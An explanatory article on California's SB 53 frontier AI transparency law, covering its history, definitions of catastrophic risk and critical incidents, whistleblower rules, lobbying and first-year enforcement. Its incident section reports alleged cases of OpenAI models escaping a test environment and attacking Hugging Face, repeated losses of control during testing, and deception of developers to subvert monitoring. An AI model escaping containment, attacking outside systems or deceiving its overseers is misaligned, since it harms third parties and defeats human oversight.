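# California's SB 53 and the claim that it is the first US frontier AI safety law

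## How SB 53 came about and who called it the first

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also gives whistleblower protection to certain employees. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier one. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In the Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he called it "the first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation". Many news reports repeated the phrase, often in a broader form. Whether the claim is true depends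 on how one defines "frontier AI", "safety law" and "first".

### Frontier models and training compute

Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are AI models trained on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the term this way and names eight examples from March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek's R1.

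"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know whether the law covers it. SB 53 therefore defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation (often written FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. The law counts the total number of operations used in training, regardless of the computer's speed, and includes later fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data. A data center performing 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because no machine works at its theoretical maximum throughout.

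The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve fairly regularly as developers train them with more computing power. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the threshold as a simple but imprecise filter that picks out potentially dangerous models for regulators to examine more closely. Training compute is also easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that compute is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to its risks. It concludes that compute should trigger scrutiny but should not settle high-stakes decisions by itself.

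*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) put the leading models of the time between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25, which covered models already at the frontier, while a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the next generation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that, as of February 2025, no known model had crossed 10^26. The bill that the California Legislature sent the governor in 2024 used the 10^26 threshold, which no publicly known model had reached at the time.

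### SB 1047 and the veto

That bill was SB 1047, Wiener's first attempt. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as costly fine-tuned versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a poorly supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

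Many of the duties would have applied before training began. A developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General.

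SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to approve yearly updates to the compute threshold. The largest fines, for violations that caused death, injury or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety, would have risen with the cost of training. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model at the $100 million floor, that comes to $10 million and $30 million.

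The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate then approved the amended text 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The technology industry strongly opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, called an unusual move for a state bill.

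Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted while Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored the setting in which people used a system, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions if a large model performed them. Finally, he said the bill lacked an empirical basis, and he wanted rules that were informed by an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing and that could keep pace with them.

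Some of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 are hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold, so it also covers only the largest models, and it applies regardless of the setting in which they are used. SB 1047 could also have adapted over time, since it provided for yearly updates to the threshold. The objection that did shape SB 53 was the one about evidence. A legislature that does not yet know which safeguards work can reasonably start by requiring companies to disclose what they do, as SB 53 does. Stricter measures are still under consideration, however. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on "kill switches" and mandatory independent verification, both of which closely resemble provisions he had vetoed.

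### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers on the missing "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, on June 17.

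The report starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Rules written early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof of harm may leave no time to respond. It therefore recommends policy that produces evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". Because companies know the most about their own models, it argues, the state should rely on their expertise while making sure that others can check their claims. The argument draws partly on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed research into their products, and energy companies, which documented climate risks internally. Both cases showed why expert knowledge inside an industry needs an outside check.

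Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and pre-release tests, that the state set up a system for reporting harmful incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They also favored third-party evaluation. They called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged lawmakers to keep the power to change the metric as well as the number. Since the veto, developers had made much of their progress by using more computing power while a model runs, and the training compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen. Both trends were new reasons for caution about thresholds, because they make training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do.

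The report clearly influenced SB 53, though it argued neither for nor against any particular bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-authored by Cuéllar, traces the law's approach directly to the earlier report.

### From introduction to signature

Wiener introduced SB 53 without waiting for the working group. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) reproduces the bill's official history, which follows.

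| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| March 25 to May 23 | Three Senate committees approve it | 13–0, 13–0, 6–0 |
| May 28 | The Senate passes it | 37–0 |
| July 8 | Wiener's amendments expand it in the Assembly | |
| September 5 | The Assembly makes the last amendments | |
| September 12 | The Assembly passes it | 59–7 |
| September 13 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 29–8 |
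| September 29 | Newsom signs it; it becomes Chapter 138 of the year's statutes | |

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses gave a different Assembly count, 45–7, in its analysis of *SB 53* (2025), which it released before the full roll call was available.

SB 53 was still a modest bill when the California Senate passed it in May with no votes against. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for startups and academic researchers. Wiener announced that he was adding rules on disclosure and incident reporting on July 9, in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). This was three weeks after the working group's report and one week after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The bill drew votes against it only after this change, though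 it still required far less of developers than SB 1047 had. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". By then, amendments over the summer had removed, among other things, a requirement for independent audits.

### Three versions of "first"

Newsom's sentence limits the claim to the United States ("in the nation") and to the most advanced models ("frontier"). Wiener had used similar limits from the start. His July release promised a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies", and a second release in September, *What They Are Saying* (2025), described the "nation's first transparency requirements for safety plans on the most advanced AI models". Policy analysts mostly did the same. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls California the first state to enact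 a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the "first enforceable regulatory framework in the United States" for the most advanced systems.

The narrow claim is that SB 53 is the first US law on frontier AI safety, though the wording varies by speaker. Wiener wrote of transparency, Newsom of safety, and Brookings added "enforceable". "First" can also mean the first measure that a legislature passed, that a governor signed, or that bound anyone. Newsom spoke of "enacting", which refers to signing the bill. Wiener was already saying "first-in-the-nation" in July, before the Assembly had voted.

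Headline writers tended to drop "frontier", which widened the claim to the first American AI safety law of any kind. POLITICO Pro's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* also called SB 53 "the nation's first AI safety law" in its summary. BET's *California Enacts Nation’s First AI Safety Law* made the wider claim in its headline but opened with a narrower one, citing Politico, that SB 53 was the first law to make AI companies disclose their safety practices. The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* added the qualifier "sweeping", and CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI transparency law* called it a transparency law instead of a safety law. Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law* had the widest wording, with a headline that mentions neither safety nor frontier models. Its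 text calls SB 53 the nation's first AI safety regulation and, two sentences later, the "first frontier model safety legislation in the country to become law".

Other outlets were more careful. VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) referred to "some of the first-in-the-nation regulations on large-scale AI models". The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) opened with "one of the strongest sets of regulations in the nation", which describes the law's strength rather than whether it was first.

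The third version, which makes SB 53 the first in the world, seems to have grown out of a much narrower claim. Under the heading "World-first requirements", Wiener's September release contrasted SB 53, which makes companies publish their safety plans, with the EU AI Act, which has them give the plans privately to a government agency. But the text of the release applied "world-first" to only one provision, the duty to report certain incidents in which an AI system deceives its own developer about the controls placed on it. The Star's *US state enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants* (2025) kept that limit, reporting that advocates called the duty a "world-first provision". Keen's *California Governor Signs Groundbreaking Bill on Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures*, an article on the website of Duquesne University's law school, dropped the limit and called SB 53 the "first piece of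 legislation creating a regulatory framework for advanced AI models", without naming a country.

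## What the law requires and of whom

### Two tiers of developer

SB 53 places most of its rules in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of California's Business and Professions Code, and its whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. The enacted text defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

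Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^25. Neither stage reaches 10^26 alone, but section 22757.11 counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. If the company had $400 million in revenue last year, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, and it has only the lighter duties. If a much richer corporation controlled it, the parent's revenue would count too, and the company would have the full set of duties.

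It is less clear whether the law applies to a startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The computing power used in the original training run counts toward the model's total, so the startup's version could itself be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the computing power the startup itself uses would count toward making it a frontier developer.

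| Duty | Section | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | 22757.12(a)–(b) | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report | 22757.12(c)(1) | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | 22757.12(c)(2) | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 22757.12(d) | No | Yes |
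| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | 22757.12(e) | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | 22757.13(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Allow covered employees to raise concerns without retaliation | Labor Code 1107.1(a) | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Labor Code 1107.1(e) | No | Yes |

The civil penalties in section 22757.15 apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to do so.

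### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

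- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. If a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal small sums, the total could pass $1 billion without meeting the definition. The oversight condition also excludes any cyberattack that criminals closely direct with a model as their tool, however much damage it does.

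The definition expressly excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### What developers must publish and report

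A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
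5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, from tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

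SB 53 prescribes the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to write under them, so it is wrong to describe the law as imposing "state-mandated safety standards." For example, a developer must explain its approach to outside assessment but need not hire an assessor. The developer must also comply with its framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable but gives companies a reason to promise little or write vaguely. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and justify the change.

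Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report includes details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years.

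"Deploy" means making a model available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report. Section 22757.12(d) partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), California's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule". They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

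Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they comply with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OES can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead if it finds the rule at least substantially equivalent.

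Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Reports of $10 million fines do not match the enacted text, although penalties for several violations could add up to that amount.

SB 53 sets no state safety standard for models, and it does not require developers to undergo independent audits, get approval before release, or have a means of shutting a model down. The Legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach in its findings, where it wrote that the law aims to increase transparency and that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law also provides for a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster, but only if the state funds the work.

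### Critical safety incidents and the Hugging Face attack

Section 22757.11 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
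- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An incident in July 2026, during the law's first year, tested this definition. OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The fullest official account is the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI that November. Its claims remain allegations. The analysis below assumes that the experimental models exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.

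The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. The attack has no known casualties, so it meets neither clause, even though the complaint describes it as a loss of control.

The conduct fits two of the three kinds listed in the catastrophe clause: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The clause also requires a certain scale of harm, and nobody has reported harm to more than 50 people or anything close to $1 billion in damage. A catastrophic risk arguably begins to materialize before the harm reaches that size, but the more natural reading is that the catastrophe itself has to happen.

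The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that requires no actual harm. Escaping a test environment defeats a control, but a model can do that by exploiting a technical flaw, without deceiving anyone. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models often behave deceptively, but its account of this attack stresses a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and warning signs that OpenAI "ignored or missed". Those allegations suggest weak containment and poor monitoring more than deception.

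The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to subvert its controls. The models were under evaluation, but a test of hacking skill has a different purpose, so a model that deceived its developer during such a test could still trigger the clause. If the exception covered everything that happens in any evaluation, the clause would not apply during much of the period in which developers work with their newest models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards at that stage.

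The last condition is that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised attack on an outside company is evidence of such a risk, although the law does not define the baseline for "increased". On the public facts, then, the main question under the deception clause is whether the agents deceived OpenAI or got past it without deception. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, which makes this question harder to settle.

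The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported in September 2026. That is clearly right for three of the clauses and defensible, though less certain, for the deception clause. Wiener responded that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. That bill's pre-training duties would have dealt with the testing stage more directly, but they might not have prevented the attack.

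According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 does not require a company to report such events, however often they happen, unless someone is hurt or one of the other clauses applies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI itself had asked for a stronger law in August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

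### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team clearly qualifies, but an engineer who trains models, a product manager or a salesperson probably does not, even if they see the same danger. The definition does not mention contractors or outside advisers.

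A covered employee can disclose information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the concern. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that protected activity contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without that activity. Successful plaintiffs can recover attorney's fees.

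Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards. The main reply is that SB 53 expressly preserves California's existing general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, for people its own protections don't cover. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a breach of SB 53 to the state can therefore still claim protection.

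That reply answers part of the criticism. Section 1102.5 protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of law, whereas employees covered by SB 53 can also report a serious danger that may be legal. Since SB 53 sets no safety standards, a company could take a great risk without violating it. An engineer not covered by SB 53 who reported that risk would need to point to some other law to be protected. "Illusion" fairly describes what SB 53 adds for most of an AI company's staff, though the word is too strong for the protection as a whole.

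SB 53 protects even covered employees only when they speak to the recipients it lists, and outside evaluators are not among them. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information.

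Developers must report a theft of model weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, because the reporting duty uses the Business and Professions Code definition. Some accounts say that a theft causing only property damage must also be reported. This common error comes from the Labor Code section, which has a broader definition that includes such thefts. That definition only helps determine who is a covered employee. For example, it brings in someone whose job is to prevent thefts that would cause purely financial loss.

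### The first year of compliance and enforcement

According to the Legislature's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks before SB 53, though not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. The main change in January 2026 was that large developers became liable for breaking their own frameworks.

The first known allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (Nolan, 2026) described the dispute as a possible first test of the law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

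The Hugging Face attack led the state to open a formal investigation in September, followed by a subpoena at the end of that month. By then, according to Duball, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations that its models might have bypassed their security or otherwise affected their services. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

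Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the more specific allegation that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If that document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, such a failure could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. An incident that falls below the reporting threshold can therefore still involve a breach of the law.

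Yet the complaint's title page lists California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law as the legal grounds, and does not mention SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for civil penalties in cases like this, while Bonta is also seeking a court order against the conduct and the surrender of profits. The penalties he seeks, $2,500 per violation from each defendant, are individually far smaller than those under SB 53 but could add up across many violations. SB 53 leaves these older laws intact. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known.

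The first official reports are due around January 1, 2027. OES must begin publishing annual, anonymized information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. A low incident count would be weak evidence of how often models escape control, because developers don't have to report most such events. The Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two tiers of developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The Legislature would then decide whether to change the definitions.

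## Who supported and opposed the law, and what they changed

Because of a late change to the bill, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General decide by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and several of the bill's stricter provisions before the final votes to try to address the technology industry's objections.

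### Positions in September 2025

The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organizations that help a legislator develop and promote it. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists dozens of supporters, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the University of California and Common Sense Media. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer among them.

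Anthropic wrote to the committee that it would prefer a federal law, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said the bill would formalize what it and its main competitors already did, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. It preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended, and gave their reasons in a joint letter. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before.

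OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz appear on neither list, though they may still have taken part in the debate. Google and Meta, for example, are members of CCIA. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, objected that the bill regulated how companies develop AI, which he said could entrench the largest ones.

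In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI asked California to avoid duplicating the rules of "similar democratic regimes". The company had just announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It had also agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models for capabilities relevant to national security. OpenAI proposed that California presume that the Code's signatories were complying with the state's own rules, as PYMNTS reported, and that it take agreements with the federal center into account.

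Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the letter sought to "gut" SB 53 by exempting any company that worked with the federal government on evaluations, according to The Decoder. The proposal would have let a company meet its California obligations largely through commitments it had made elsewhere, but the enacted law accepts federal substitutes only for incident reporting.

### What the last amendments changed

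The committee had approved an earlier version of the bill 10–0. Its September analysis lists the main changes since then:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |
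| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General could make them by regulation | Department of Technology recommends them to the Legislature |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to OES |
| False or misleading statements | No exemption for good faith | Exempt if made reasonably and in good faith |
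| City and county rules on frontier models | Not preempted | Preempted |

The committee said these changes responded to "opposition concerns" but did not link any of them to a particular group. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reported that the law "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". In their joint letter, the trade groups thanked Wiener for recent improvements, which suggests lobbying had some effect. But the higher revenue threshold conflicted with one of the letter's main arguments, that the law should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size.

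Dropping the audits left the state without a routine outside check on whether companies follow their frameworks. The committee noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The bill's whistleblower protection also stopped covering contractors, including outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The change to the definition of critical safety incidents became important in 2026. Under the earlier version, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, if that version covered a loss of control that injured no one.

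### The main objections

OpenAI warned in the post introducing its letter that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) gave examples of how state rules differed. New York's bill, which was then awaiting the governor's decision, would have required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and would have imposed much larger fines.

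Such differences add work, but a company can still comply with both laws. It can meet the shorter deadline everywhere, and one published framework could satisfy several states. The problem would be more serious if states required incompatible safeguards, but SB 53 lets developers choose their own. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

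OpenAI's complaint that SB 53 duplicates EU rules is partly self-defeating, because greater overlap should mean less extra work for companies, which can reuse much of their documentation. Presuming that signatories of the EU Code comply with SB 53 would also have made it harder for California to enforce its own law, including the public disclosure that Wiener saw as its advantage over the EU rules.

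CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued that a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. They cited the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. The group gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

This criticism of the revenue test is fair, because a startup with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could train a frontier model and still have only the lighter duties. Anthropic defended the lighter duties by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. However, DeepSeek is a weak example because it released R1 before any known model had crossed the compute threshold. SB 53 would not have covered R1 even without a revenue test.

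The trade groups also had several practical complaints:

- **Penalties:** They said a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" was excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The $1 million is only a maximum, however.
- **Deadlines:** They argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The law lets developers amend a report when they learn more.
- **Secrecy:** They feared that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the risk summaries that companies send to OES. The law requires OES to limit access to staff who need the information, but that does not guarantee security.
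- **Modified models:** They wanted the law to say that a developer is not responsible for versions that unaffiliated companies have substantially changed. The final text does not say so, and CCIA repeated the objection after Newsom signed it.

Supporters of stronger regulation had the opposite concern, that disclosure means little if nobody checks it. In the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI said its framework did not require certain safeguards because the model lacked "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. Nolan reported that OpenAI based this judgment on substitute tests and the opinions of its own experts, while acknowledging that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Some safety researchers disputed OpenAI's reading of the framework. Under SB 53, the company writes the commitment, chooses the test and interprets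 the result, and outsiders can challenge its judgment only afterward, using whatever information it has published.

CCIA argued that mandatory audits would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". A better defense of the law is the working group's argument that disclosure produces evidence for later rules. That argument justifies starting with disclosure but not stopping there. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

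### The Encode subpoena

In October 2025, after SB 53 had become law, Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and Calvin as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued the company. In the subpoena, OpenAI asked who funded Encode and whether it had been in contact with Musk. Calvin said OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to imply that Musk was behind its critics. He denied that Musk had funded Encode or had anything to do with SB 53.

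OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied the accusation. He said the subpoenas were a normal part of preserving evidence, and that Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit had raised questions about its funding.

OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask Encode about its links to Musk, because Encode had intervened in the case. OpenAI's broad requests to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had also supported SB 53, are harder to explain. The group's founder wrote on X that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring (Fortune, 2025). Such a demand could discourage criticism whatever its purpose, but it does not prove that OpenAI intended to intimidate anyone. There is no public evidence that the subpoenas changed the bill.

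### The federal threat

Opponents of state AI laws also hoped the federal government would override them. GovTech noted that President Trump's 2025 spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation when the working group published its report. The Senate removed the moratorium in July, but if it had stayed in, it could have blocked SB 53 before the bill reached Newsom.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and tied some federal broadband funding to states' AI policies.

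An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To displace SB 53, the administration would need a court to strike it down or Congress to pass a law that preempts it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress set a national framework and preempt state laws that placed undue burdens on AI. Congress had not enacted such a framework by early December.

SB 53 remains in force. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit challenging it was publicly known, possibly because the law requires little that the largest developers were not already doing, so few of them have much to gain from a challenge.

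### How positions changed in 2026

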